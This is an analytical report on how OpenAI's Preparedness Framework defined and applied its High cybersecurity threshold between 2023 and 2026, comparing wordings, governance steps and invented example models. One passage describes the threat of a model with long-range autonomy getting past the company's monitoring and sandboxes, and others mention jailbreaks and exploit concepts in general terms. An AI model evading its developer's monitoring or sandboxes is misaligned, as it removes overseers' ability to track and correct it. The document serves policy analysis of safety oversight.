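# OpenAI's High cybersecurity threshold: how its definition changed and how it was first applied

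## What is the High threshold, and what depends on it?

High is a level of dangerous ability in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for testing whether its AI models could cause large-scale harm and deciding which safeguards they need. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if OpenAI judges that it could make serious cyberattacks markedly more common. OpenAI first set out the policy in the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023, and replaced that version with version 2, the *Preparedness Framework*, on 15 April 2025. Both versions have a High level for cybersecurity, but they differ in how they define it and in what OpenAI must do once a model reaches it.

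The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's own policy, and the company chose its thresholds. In May 2026 OpenAI added a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal duties in California and the European Union, but OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Version 2's thresholds were still in use on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI applied them to a new model in *Path to Astra* (2026). Two weeks earlier, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had said it would develop the framework further.

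### Severe harm

The framework covers only severe harms. In version 2, OpenAI defines these as harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or that cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. In the beta, OpenAI used the same dollar figure to define "catastrophic risk", but referred to "many individuals" instead of thousands of people. A ransomware attack that shuts one hospital for a week would fall far short of both definitions. OpenAI says its other safety work addresses such smaller harms, and that it set the bar high so that the worst risks get proportionate attention.

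The 2026 legal companion sets a much lower bar of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. Yet its middle tier for cyberattacks repeats the 2025 wording of High almost unchanged. This suggests that the description of what a model can do is only loosely connected to how much damage OpenAI expects from it.

OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into categories, which version 2 calls Tracked Categories, and sets thresholds for each. An ability qualifies if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", meaning attackers could not already achieve the same result, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. The beta's categories were cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and a group covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Version 2's categories are biological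 and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

### The security terms

OpenAI uses security terms to describe hacking ability. An exploit is code or a method that uses a flaw in software to make it do what an attacker wants. For example, a web page could install the attacker's program on any computer whose browser opens it. A proof of concept shows that an exploit is possible but is not ready for use in an attack. A researcher might build a page that only opens the calculator on a visitor's computer. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, or an exploit for such a flaw, such as a bug in a messaging app that spies use for months before the app's maker learns of it.

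A hardened target is a system that its owners or makers have configured and defended to resist attack, such as an up-to-date iPhone. In the beta, OpenAI's example of a high-value exploit was a "zero-click" exploit for the iPhone's operating system, which works without the owner tapping on anything. An end-to-end cyber operation covers every stage of an attack, from first access to final goal. For example, an intruder logs in to a laptop with a stolen password, moves from there to the company's servers, and copies the customer database. A bottleneck is a scarce skill, cost or delay that limits how many attacks people can carry out, or how good the attacks are. For example, a gang may have a thousand stolen passwords but only one member who can use a password to take control of a network.

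### Four levels, then two

In 2023 OpenAI graded models as Low, Medium, High or Critical in every category. A model was Low in cybersecurity if it was useful to attackers only for work other than programming, such as translation or finding confidential facts in a pile of documents. It reached Medium when it made skilled operators much faster, for example more than twice as fast, at tasks such as turning a known exploit into an attack or staying undetected. It reached High when it could do expert work against hardened targets without human help. OpenAI called its estimates of these boundaries speculative and expected to refine them.

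Version 2 keeps only the High and Critical thresholds. High now covers abilities that significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, which in cybersecurity means removing bottlenecks to broadly familiar kinds of attack. Critical covers a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI presented the change as a simplification, with each threshold tied to specific commitments.

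OpenAI said it dropped Low and Medium because they had played no operational part in its preparedness work. That is true of Low, but it is harder to reconcile with the beta's text on Medium, which was the highest score at which OpenAI could release a model. A public move from Low to Medium had also shown outsiders that a model was getting closer to High. Under version 2, they now have to infer that from individual test results.

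### Who decides

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), whose members come from across the company, reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, makes the final decision. The board of directors oversees the process through its Safety and Security Committee and can reverse a decision.

Version 2 sets out the steps in more detail. Before a release, staff run automated tests on the model. Each test has a canary threshold (version 2 calls it an "indicative threshold"), a preset score that signals that the model may have reached a capability level. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report. SAG then either decides whether the model has crossed the capability threshold or asks for a "deep dive", which can include attacks by human experts or assessment by an outside body. SAG is supposed to weigh all the available evidence,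 including how good the tests are, rather than rely on the test scores alone.

If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm, the protection against each, the evidence that the protections work, and the remaining risk. SAG can then recommend release, request more testing of the safeguards, or propose stronger safeguards or a different kind of release.

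SAG has only an advisory role. Leadership appoints its members and chair for one-year terms and can make decisions without it. In both versions, OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster". No outsider has to approve a release either. OpenAI has committed to bringing in third-party evaluators only when it thinks a model warrants deeper testing and suitable evaluators are available. The board is therefore the only body that can formally overrule the chief executive.

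The beta also gave a large role to a Preparedness team, which was to run the tests and send a monthly report to SAG, leadership and the board. Version 2's list of decision-makers does not include that team. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains.

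### What a High rating led to in 2023

Under the beta, a model got two scores in each category. OpenAI would first test versions without mitigations (the beta's word for safeguards), tuned to bring out the worst the model could do. It would then run the same tests with the mitigations in place.

If a model scored High before mitigation, OpenAI had to tighten its security to prevent anyone from stealing the model and using it without the safeguards. It also could not release the model until mitigations had lowered the score to Medium or below. If the score stayed High, OpenAI could still develop the model further.

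The beta contains a worked example about persuasion. The Preparedness team reports that a newly trained model scores High, and the chair of SAG accepts the evidence. Staff then agree on mitigations and on security to stop foreign disinformation groups, the likely thieves, from stealing the model. Leadership approves the plan, and the board does not overturn it. Later tests still rate the model High without the mitigations, but Medium with them. An outside auditor confirms the results, and OpenAI clears the model for release.

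### What a High rating leads to since 2025

Version 2 has one rating, which describes what the model can do. OpenAI measures this on a version of the model that almost never refuses requests on safety grounds, so safeguards don't affect the rating. A High model remains High after release. To release it, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

OpenAI can argue this for malicious users in several ways. It can show that they cannot get dangerous help from the model, because it refuses and withstands jailbreaks, which are tricks to get around its refusals. It can show that monitoring would catch abusers before they did harm on an unacceptable scale. Or it can limit access to people it has grounds to trust, for instance by checking their identity. OpenAI can combine these arguments, as long as together they address every plausible known route to severe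 harm.

A High rating also requires security practices to protect the model itself, including strict limits on which employees have access, round-the-clock monitoring and regular outside audits. A High rating in cybersecurity further requires safeguards against the model acting harmfully on its own when OpenAI uses it widely inside the company. OpenAI promises to publish information about the safeguards on any High model it releases, though it may redact or summarise it.

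Under one clause, OpenAI may loosen its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

### Why the same word now does different work

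The beta barred OpenAI from releasing a model that still scored High after mitigation. Under version 2, such releases are expected, and OpenAI has made several since February 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing High-risk models with safeguards, whereas previously it would release nothing above Medium.

The beta also allowed OpenAI to release a model with High ability, as long as the mitigated version scored Medium. The biggest change was in the evidence required. In 2023 OpenAI had to show a lower score on the same tests, an approach that the change log of version 2 calls "flawed". The log does not explain the flaw at length, but these scores can mislead in two ways. A model trained to refuse will do badly on a hacking test simply because it refuses, so its score may reveal little about what happens when a determined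 user gets past the refusals. Identity checks and account bans, meanwhile, may stop attackers without changing the model's score at all. The beta named release to trusted parties as a potentially effective mitigation, but rerunning the capability tests could hardly have measured its effect.

So version 2 corrected a real defect but removed a fixed limit. OpenAI did not quantify "sufficiently". It set no maximum rate of successful jailbreaks, for example, and no deadline for catching an abuser. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the AI Lab Watch blog, found the new structure more sensible than the old, but objected that the parts on safeguards mostly specify no level of assurance, so that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That seems right about the text, although the old limit was less definite than it looked. Medium in cybersecurity depended on a gain in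 productivity, but OpenAI gave only an example figure for that gain, and SAG and leadership would have had to judge whether a mitigated model met it.

The change also makes it easier for OpenAI to declare a model High. Under the beta framework, that finding put the launch at risk until the score came down. Now OpenAI can make the finding early, or as a precaution, and still release on schedule if leadership accepts that the safeguards suffice. If the 2025 wording set a lower threshold than the old one, more models would have to carry safeguards, but none would be barred from release just for reaching it. If it set a higher threshold, OpenAI could release more capable hacking tools without the framework requiring safeguards for them.

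### Timeline

- 18 December 2023: OpenAI published the beta of the Preparedness Framework, with four levels.
- 15 April 2025: OpenAI published version 2, with two levels and a new definition of High in cybersecurity.
- December 2025: OpenAI warned that its coming models could reach High in cybersecurity.
- February 2026: OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that it treated as High in cybersecurity.
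- 7 August 2026: OpenAI announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model then in development.
- 1 September 2026: OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the first model at that level, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported.

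## How did the definition change between 2023 and 2025?

Under OpenAI's 2023 definition, a model reached High in cybersecurity if it could break into well-defended systems by itself. In 2025 the company based the definition on a model's effect instead, so a model now reaches High if it removes something that currently limits how many attacks people can carry out. Both definitions give two routes to High, and a model needs to meet only one. The middle column of the table shows OpenAI's wording from the beta, and the right-hand column shows its wording from version 2.

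| Part of the definition | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| General test | None | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" |
| Place of the two routes | They are the whole definition | They follow the words "including by" |
| What OpenAI rates | "Tool-augmented model" | "The model" |
| Exploit route | "can identify and develop proofs-of-concept for high-value exploits" | "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities" |
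| Targets on the exploit route | "against hardened targets" | None named |
| New techniques | "potentially involving novel exploitation techniques" | Not mentioned |
| Operations route | "can end-to-end execute cyber operations involving the above tasks" | "automating end-to-end cyber operations" |
| Targets on the operations route | Hardened, because "the above tasks" concern hardened targets | "against reasonably hardened targets" |
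| Plan supplied by people | "provided with a detailed strategy" | Not mentioned |
| Human involvement | "without human intervention", on both routes | "automating", on both routes |

OpenAI also rewrote its description of the whole cybersecurity category. In 2023, the category covered using a model to disrupt the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems. In 2025, it covered a model's ability to help develop tools and carry out operations for defence as well as offence.

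### The two routes of 2023

To reach High by the exploit route, a model had to find a flaw in a hardened target, work out how to exploit it and build a proof of concept, all without human help. "Tool-augmented" meant that testers could connect the model to other software, such as programs for running code or for watching how an app uses memory. For example, a model would be High if testers gave it an up-to-date phone operating system and the usual research tools, left it alone for a week, and it produced a message that could take over the phone without the user tapping anything. Finding a way into a ten-year-old home router would not count, because any hobbyist could already break into one.

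The operations route required the model to carry out a whole attack, but people could first give it a detailed strategy, for example by choosing the victim and planning the stages. OpenAI restricted this route to operations "involving the above tasks", which seems to mean finding and developing high-value exploits. Read literally, the restriction excludes even a complete break-in if it relies on stolen passwords and published exploits.

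The literal reading also makes the operations route largely redundant. A model that can develop a high-value exploit during an attack can presumably develop one outside it, and would already be High. The route would matter mainly for a model that could find the exploit only with the strategy's guidance on where to look. OpenAI may have meant "involving" more loosely, but it did not explain the phrase.

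The supplied strategy also distinguished High from Critical, which required a model to devise a novel strategy when given only a general goal.

### Why OpenAI chose scarce exploits

OpenAI gave a rationale for each level in the beta. It described high-value exploits, such as the zero-click iPhone exploit, as scarce, generally effective against hardened platforms, and "easily productionizable", meaning that attackers can easily turn them into usable tools. This helps explain why a proof of concept was enough for High, since little work would remain to turn it into a usable tool.

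OpenAI contrasted this ability with weaker kinds of flaw-finding. The results of weaker flaw-finding were already cheap and "fairly liquid" on the markets where brokers and criminals trade exploits, so a buyer could get them quickly. A gang that can buy a working exploit for an outdated office program gains little from a model that finds another. OpenAI wrote that such abilities "do not meaningfully address a bottleneck for attackers". But few people can make the scarce exploits, so most attackers go without them. A model that produced them on demand "would unblock many" and would be useful to attackers of many skill levels.

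OpenAI justified the operations route more briefly. End-to-end execution would "dramatically accelerate the quality or quantity of professional cyberattacks".

OpenAI was therefore already using the bottleneck in 2023 to explain why a particular feat deserved the label High. In 2025 it moved the bottleneck from the rationale into the definition, which changed what assessors have to establish. Under the beta, they had to find out whether a model could perform the feat, because OpenAI had already argued that the feat would remove a bottleneck. Under version 2, they also have to judge what holds attackers back, which they can't learn from testing the model alone.

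In 2023 OpenAI treated some bottlenecks as less serious than others. In its rationale for Low, the lowest rating, it called non-programming tasks "a sizable bottleneck for threat actors". These included work such as summarising emails, which takes good English and some understanding of politics or technology. OpenAI still rated a model that helped only with such tasks Low, because the skills were not very specialised. It did not rank bottlenecks this way in version 2.

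### Medium, the step below

A model reached Medium if it made skilled operators much faster. OpenAI's example was ">2x time saved", meaning that a task took less than half as long with the model. The tasks that counted included black-box exploitation (attacking a system without seeing its code), moving through a network towards a goal, picking out valuable information, and reacting to defenders.

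OpenAI again argued that the skill to carry out cyberattacks is rare, because people generally learn it from experience. A model that replaces or speeds up a professional would therefore improve the quality or quantity of attacks. OpenAI also counted help to less capable groups, possibly working for a state, that rely on bought tools, phishing and other known methods. It gave Russian disinformation groups as an example.

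The beta left a wide gap between Medium and High. Under its wording, a model that made experts fifty times as fast but needed an expert at every step would have stayed at Medium, because it could not work without human intervention. A model that attacked poorly defended companies without human help would apparently have stayed there too, since it would not have needed any high-value exploit. Version 2 has no Medium, so OpenAI must now place each of these models either at High or below every threshold.

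### The risk behind the 2025 definition

In version 2, OpenAI tied High to the balance between offence and defence. It wrote that removing the bottlenecks on malicious activity "may upset the current cyberoffense-cyberdefense balance" by automating existing kinds of attack and increasing their volume. The argument depends on both sides being short of skilled people. A gang with one expert can attack only so many companies a month, and a company's security staff can investigate only so many alarms a day. If a model did the expert's work, attacks could increase much faster than defenders' capacity to handle them, even if none of them used a new method.

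OpenAI added a second risk, to itself. A model that also had Long-range Autonomy, the ability to carry out a long and harmful series of actions without human direction, might get past the company's monitoring and sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments). OpenAI might then be unable to track and reduce all the other risks. In the beta's cybersecurity table, OpenAI had mentioned attacks on its own infrastructure only under Critical.

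### The terms of the 2025 definition

A bottleneck is "existing" if it holds attackers back now, but OpenAI did not set a date for the comparison. It did set dates for High in the other two Tracked Categories, measuring help with biological and chemical weapons against the tools of 2021 and help for OpenAI's researchers against 2024. Without a fixed date, the cyber test could shift as the technology spreads, because once one company's model has removed a bottleneck, a rival model with the same ability arguably has no bottleneck left to remove. OpenAI probably did not intend this, but it uses the 2021 baseline in its "net new" criterion only to decide which risks to track, not to define High.

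OpenAI also did not specify how much a model must ease a bottleneck to count as removing it. A model that cuts a day of expert work to an hour would greatly ease a shortage of experts, but a gang using it would still need an expert.

The two routes to High could be requirements or examples, depending on the meaning of "including". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* treats automation as a requirement, and objects that AI might "massively boost humans" before it automates attacks, which would already be frightening. But "including" normally introduces examples, which suggests that a model could also reach High in a third way, perhaps by making each expert fifty times as productive. The objection is still serious, because both of OpenAI's examples and its account of the risk involve automation, so an assessor could cite the text to justify waiting for automation.

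"Automating" replaced "without human intervention" in both routes. The phrases are close in meaning, but automation usually allows some human involvement, as in a car factory that uses robots but still employs people. Other parts of version 2 suggest that OpenAI distinguished between the two. It used "without human intervention" to define Critical in the same table. It also made Long-range Autonomy a separate category, and said the danger to its own controls would arise when a model had that autonomy as well. On this reading, a model could be High in cybersecurity even if a person chose its victims or restarted it when it got stuck. OpenAI did not say how much human help would keep a model below High.

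OpenAI does not define "reasonably hardened" either. It calls the targets at Critical "hardened", so "reasonably hardened" presumably describes targets that are less well defended. A plausible example is a company that installs security updates promptly, requires a second login step and pays staff to watch for intruders, but lacks the defences of a bank's payment system. The phrase applies only to the operations route.

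On the natural reading, an "operationally relevant" vulnerability is one that attackers could use in a real attack, which means that victims run the software, attackers can reach the flaw, and exploiting it gets them something they want. A flaw that a teacher planted in a practice program would not qualify. The new term tests for usefulness, whereas the 2023 term, "high-value", was closer to a test of scarcity. A flaw in a common file server may be useful to a ransomware gang even if exploits for it are cheap. In its 2023 rationale, OpenAI expressly set aside abilities that were already cheap to buy. In 2025 only the general test could exclude them, because a model that finds what attackers can already buy does not seem to remove a bottleneck.

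The exploit route also requires both "discovery and exploitation", so a model that only finds flaws does not qualify that way. OpenAI's position on this changed little. In the beta's rationale for Low, it had said that the harm came less from identifying individual flaws than from building an exploit and using it against a target.

### Later and rival wordings

OpenAI later clarified some of these terms in a different document, the Frontier Governance Framework. The framework's middle cyber tier closely follows the wording of High but specifies that the model gives substantial help to "small organizations". Its examples include technical novelty in finding and exploiting flaws, long stealthy campaigns or short aggressive ones, and enough consistency to increase the damage or avoid discovery. Material technical help to an active operation that uses known methods can still belong to the tier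 below. These details would make High easier to apply, but version 2 does not contain them.

Amazon's threshold is more specific than OpenAI's 2025 definition about whom a model must help. According to a table of developers' cyber thresholds in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), a model reaches Amazon's Critical level if it enables a "moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, to discover "new, high-value vulnerabilities" and automate their exploitation. The help must go beyond what other public research or tools would allow. OpenAI's 2025 definition names neither a type of user nor a baseline, and it dropped the earlier condition about the value of the flaws.

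### What dropped out

"Without human intervention" and "high-value" have looser successors in "automating" and "operationally relevant". Four other elements of the 2023 definition have no clear successor at High:

- "Novel exploitation techniques". The beta had "potentially" in front of this phrase, so novelty was never a condition and its removal took none away. The deletion also fits version 2's general scheme, which reserves new kinds of threat for Critical.
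- The supplied strategy. In 2023 this was a concession to the model, which could rely on a human plan. OpenAI no longer says whether people may provide one. If "end-to-end" includes the planning, a model has to do more than before on this point. If it covers only the stages of the attack itself, nothing has changed.
- Proofs of concept. OpenAI replaced the building of a demonstration with "exploitation", which could mean either a working exploit or its use against a real system.
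- "Tool-augmented". OpenAI kept the phrase for Critical. Its absence from High probably makes little difference, because OpenAI said elsewhere in version 2 that it would test models with the best available scaffolds, meaning software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks.

Some of these edits could make High easier to reach and others harder, so a list of deletions cannot settle whether the bar moved.

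### What OpenAI said about the change

Two months before it published version 2, OpenAI said in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) that the next version would reflect "refinements to our risk thresholds". It said it had learned from testing, expert feedback and new research over the previous year, but did not say which thresholds it would refine.

OpenAI did not mention the new cyber wording in any of the twelve entries in the change log attached to version 2. In the second entry, which comes closest, it gave the general meaning of High and Critical across all categories and recorded the removal of Low and Medium. In the fourth, it listed cybersecurity only as one of the areas it would track. In a separate note on changes to the categories, OpenAI explained why it split up model autonomy, moved nuclear and radiological risks to a research list, and dropped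 persuasion, but it gave no such explanation for cybersecurity.

OpenAI introduced the log with the words "Key changes include", so it did not present the list as complete. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, warned readers not to rely on it. The log left out at least one other notable change. In the beta, OpenAI had promised to test versions of its models that it had fine-tuned, or trained further, for particular kinds of misuse. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found that the company had apparently walked back this promise without highlighting the change. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also criticised the loss of the promise and, Fortune reported, wrote that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". Overall, though, he was glad that the company had updated the framework. Since the cyber wording was not the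 only omission, leaving it out is weak evidence that OpenAI wanted to hide that change in particular.

OpenAI did not give a reason in the public announcement either. It listed six improvements there and described High only as a capability that "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", without mentioning exploits, hardened targets or bottlenecks. In the main text of version 2, OpenAI gave general grounds for the revision, including its own work on threat models, outside consultation and other companies' frameworks. It also said that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like cybersecurity, so by its own account none of them had reached the threshold it was revising.

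Staff comments from that week do little to explain why OpenAI chose bottlenecks over hardened targets. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said in Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) that the framework's purpose was "to focus on catastrophic risks", which may help explain why OpenAI dropped the lower levels. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, a company spokesperson said that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had recently stepped down as head of Preparedness, was "really closely involved" in preparing the new version, and that Agarwal had led SAG for two months. Both were well placed to explain the cyber wording, but neither article includes an explanation from them.

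OpenAI plausibly changed the cyber threshold because it had changed the general meaning of High. High now meant more harm by existing routes, and a cyber threshold built around rare and possibly novel exploits did not fit that meaning well. The 2023 rationale already contained an idea that fitted better, that a model is dangerous when it supplies what attackers lack. OpenAI has not confirmed this explanation in any of these documents. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* called the cyber thresholds "reworded but essentially unchanged", in which case the new wording needs no special explanation.

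## Did the new wording raise or lower the bar?

OpenAI probably lowered the bar overall. The 2025 wording makes it easier for a model to reach High by breaking into ordinary company networks, but it may make it harder for a model whose only strength is building rare exploits. How far the bar moved also depends on the meaning of "including by" and "existing bottlenecks", two phrases that OpenAI left ambiguous and has not interpreted consistently since.

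### The case that it fell

"Reasonably hardened" targets are easier than "hardened" ones, but perhaps not by much, because OpenAI did not use "hardened" very strictly in 2023. Its example of a hardened platform was the iPhone, but the beta's definition of Low also listed "lateral goal-directed movement on hardened targets" among the abilities a Low model must lack. Lateral movement means moving from computer to computer inside a network, and a model that could do it might only have been Medium. If a well-run company network already counted as hardened in 2023, adding "reasonably" lowered the bar only slightly.

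The change from "high-value" exploits to "operationally relevant" flaws looks larger, because the new wording could also cover a flaw in, say, a payroll program that a few thousand firms use.

OpenAI has since used the phrase more narrowly than its ordinary meaning suggests. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) describes the exploit half of High as "working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems", which is close to the 2023 wording. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company looked for "advanced" exploits. The payroll program might not count, because the card also says that flaws in web applications have limited operational relevance compared with flaws in whole systems or in the kernel, the core of an operating system.

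The word "including" could lower the bar further by letting a model reach High in a way that OpenAI did not list. OpenAI seemed to accept one such way in December 2025, when it said that a High model might "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions and did not mention automation. Two months later, the system card restated the definition as "including either by" one route or the other, which reads more like a complete list.

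The bar also depends on whether a High model must remove bottlenecks or only reduce them. OpenAI wrote that a High model "removes" them. In its report *Model Evaluation*, the security company Irregular, which tested GPT-5.3-Codex, linked the High rating to a model's potential "to reduce bottlenecks" and judged this model effective at easing them. A tool that halves an expert's hours reduces a bottleneck, and in 2023 OpenAI used roughly that gain as its example of Medium. If reducing a bottleneck were enough, High would now begin about where Medium used to. OpenAI has not endorsed that reading, which fits badly with a rating meant for severe harm.

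### The case that it rose

On its own, OpenAI's change from proofs of concept to "exploitation" raises the bar only slightly. A working attack takes more than a demonstration. An exploit that succeeds one time in five may convince a software maker that a flaw is real, but an attacker who relies on it is likely to alert the victim. This extra step is smallest for the exploits that counted in 2023, because OpenAI had chosen those partly for how easily attackers could turn them into usable tools. The step is larger for flaws in ordinary software, but in 2023 a model could not reach High with those.

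The new definition drops the 2023 provision that a person could supply the plan for an operation, and this change could matter more. There are arguments both ways about whether a person still may. In version 2, OpenAI says its tests should approximate the full capability that an attacker could extract from the model. An attacker can write a plan, so on that principle testers should be free to supply one. But OpenAI tests end-to-end operations in its Cyber Range, a set of simulated networks where the model has to construct its own plan for reaching an abstract goal. OpenAI therefore seems to expect a High model to plan, which it didn't require in 2023.

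The general test may have raised the bar the most. Under the 2023 wording, a model could qualify by performing a rare feat, whatever it cost. Now a model that performs the same feat at ten times the cost of a human team arguably fails the test, because it removes no bottleneck.

The test is stricter still if OpenAI counts only the bottleneck that limits the whole operation. Suppose a ransomware gang can break into 40 companies a month but has only enough negotiators for 10 victims. A model that raises the number of break-ins to 400 will not bring in more ransoms, because the gang can still negotiate with only 10 victims. OpenAI wrote "bottlenecks" in the plural but did not say whether a model must remove one, several or all of them.

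Nobody can observe such effects before a release, so a model's classification depends heavily on what OpenAI does when it is unsure. Version 2 leaves the decision to "holistic judgment". OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule the level out, and the Frontier Governance Framework confirms that OpenAI had treated models this way "out of an abundance of caution". If doubt is enough for a High classification, even a demanding definition can be easy to meet. But that rule is not in version 2, so OpenAI could drop it without changing the text.

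### Is either route enough by itself?

The definition's grammar suggests that automation alone is enough to meet the threshold. If a city promises to cut traffic, "including by closing the old bridge", it assumes that closing the bridge will cut traffic. Similarly, OpenAI seems to assume that a model removes a bottleneck if it automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets. An assessor who found such automation would then not need to ask about its effects.

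The purpose of the threshold, however, suggests that cost matters. OpenAI's general definition of High is a significant increase in existing risks, and automation that costs more than the people it replaces adds very little to those risks. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI also defined the middle cyber tier by a model's effect. A model belongs there if it gives small organisations "substantial capability uplift" by removing bottlenecks, and automation is only a means to that uplift. A model that only a government could afford to run would not seem to fit this description, however much it automated.

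OpenAI went further in the system card. It analysed past incidents in which attackers had done severe harm by either route, and found that every one had demanded three skills:

- finding advanced, operationally relevant exploits
- automating an attack from start to finish
- working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery

OpenAI matched a benchmark to each of the three skills and wrote that excelling on all three was "necessary but not sufficient" for High. GPT-5.2-Codex, the previous coding model, had fallen short on consistency. So although OpenAI joined the two routes with "OR", a model strong on only one would probably not reach High in practice.

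That inference is questionable because the incidents show everything an attack needs, and a model does not have to supply all of it. A gang of patient, experienced operators may lack only the exploits, and a model that provided them would give the gang everything it needed. OpenAI made a similar argument in 2023, when it said that a model able to produce scarce exploits "would unblock many" attackers. By requiring all three skills, OpenAI has set a higher bar than a plain reading of either definition would suggest.

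### Does the bar move when other tools improve?

OpenAI did not say what date to use when judging whether a bottleneck is "existing". A rival's model could remove a bottleneck first, and an equally capable OpenAI model might then not count as High, even though attackers would have two such models to choose from.

The 2021 baseline does not clearly stop a rival's model from affecting which bottlenecks count. In cybersecurity, the baseline appears only in the "net new" criterion for tracking a risk, not in the definition of High. It might still help interpret that definition. The criterion refers to "existing tools and resources", gives those of 2021 as an example, and adds "but without access to frontier AI". If "existing" has the same sense in the cyber definition, a bottleneck counts as long as it would hold back attackers who had no frontier AI, regardless of what a rival's model can do.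 But OpenAI wrote a date into the High thresholds for biology and AI self-improvement, and could easily have done the same for cybersecurity.

Version 2's provisions on rivals are better evidence that the bar stays fixed. OpenAI set conditions for loosening its safeguards after a rival releases a High model with weaker safeguards. SAG also considers other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards suffice. Both provisions assume that OpenAI's model is still High after the rival's release. If the model were no longer High, OpenAI could drop the safeguards without announcing anything, and the conditions would be pointless.

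OpenAI has also acted as if the bar were fixed. In August 2026 it said it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, at High. It had been treating models as High since February. If a bottleneck removed by one High model no longer counted for later models, GPT-5.6-Sol would have had trouble qualifying.

Other developers' thresholds depend on what a model adds to what is already available. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Google asks whether a model's help with high-impact attacks would lead to "additional expected harm at severe scale", and Amazon counts only help beyond what other public tools provide. Under either threshold, a rival's release could plausibly change a model's rating.

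The threshold set by the 2023 wording could also move. An exploit is "high-value" partly because it is scarce, and OpenAI excluded abilities that were already cheap to buy. If a rival's model had made iPhone exploits common, they would have stopped being high-value, and a model that produced more of them might no longer have counted as High. The new wording made this existing problem easier to see. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. Adding a date to the cyber definition would keep the threshold from moving.

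### Four invented models

The two definitions are easier to compare when applied to particular models. These four are invented:

- The exploit builder works alone for three months, uses $5 million of computing, and produces a message that takes over an up-to-date phone. It succeeds in one attempt out of ten, and a human team would be cheaper.
- The mass attacker breaks into small businesses that have not updated their software for years. It attacks thousands at a time for a few dollars each, and sorts through what it steals. It fails against anyone who installs updates.
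- The supervised intruder breaks into ordinary companies with up-to-date software and a second login step, finds the valuable data and copies it. It stops before each important step until a person approves.
- The plan follower can attack a hardened target and build the high-value exploit it needs, but only if an expert first writes a detailed plan. Without one it gets lost.

The table gives two verdicts for 2025. One assumes that only the listed routes count and that either is enough. The other assumes that only removing a bottleneck matters.

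| Model | December 2023 | April 2025, by the listed routes | April 2025, by the bottleneck test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit builder | High | High | Probably not High |
| Mass attacker | Not High | Not High | Probably High |
| Supervised intruder | Not High | Probably High | High if one person can supervise many attacks |
| Plan follower | High | Probably not High | High if one plan works on many victims |

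If OpenAI requires both a listed route and the removal of a bottleneck, a model is High only if it passes in both 2025 columns.

The exploit builder easily meets the 2023 definition, since OpenAI set no limit on cost. It also qualifies under the listed routes because it automates the discovery and exploitation of a relevant flaw. It probably fails the bottleneck test because attackers could get the same exploit more cheaply from people. But if the few human teams able to do this work refused to sell to criminals, even an expensive model might remove a bottleneck, since attackers could use one exploit on thousands of phones until the maker fixed the flaw.

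The mass attacker could not have been High in 2023 because it needs no high-value exploit. It also fails both listed routes, since its victims are not reasonably hardened and it uses flaws that others have already discovered. It has a stronger case under the bottleneck test. Worms have spread between unpatched computers without human help for decades, but people still had to work out which stolen files were valuable and whom to extort. A model that did this work for a few dollars a victim would remove a real limit, and OpenAI's stated worry in 2025 was an increase in "the volume of existing cyberattacks".

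Even so, OpenAI would probably not rate the mass attacker High. In the system card's threat model, it set aside "episodic, opportunistic, and low-complexity activities", including opportunistic ransomware. In the Frontier Governance Framework, it listed "coordinated campaigns affecting multiple organizations" among its examples for the lowest tier. The model would also need four million victims, each losing $50,000, to cause $200 billion of damage. By contrast, the threshold used by G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, covers powerful automated operations against "unsecured or secured targets" if they could cause critical damage, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*.

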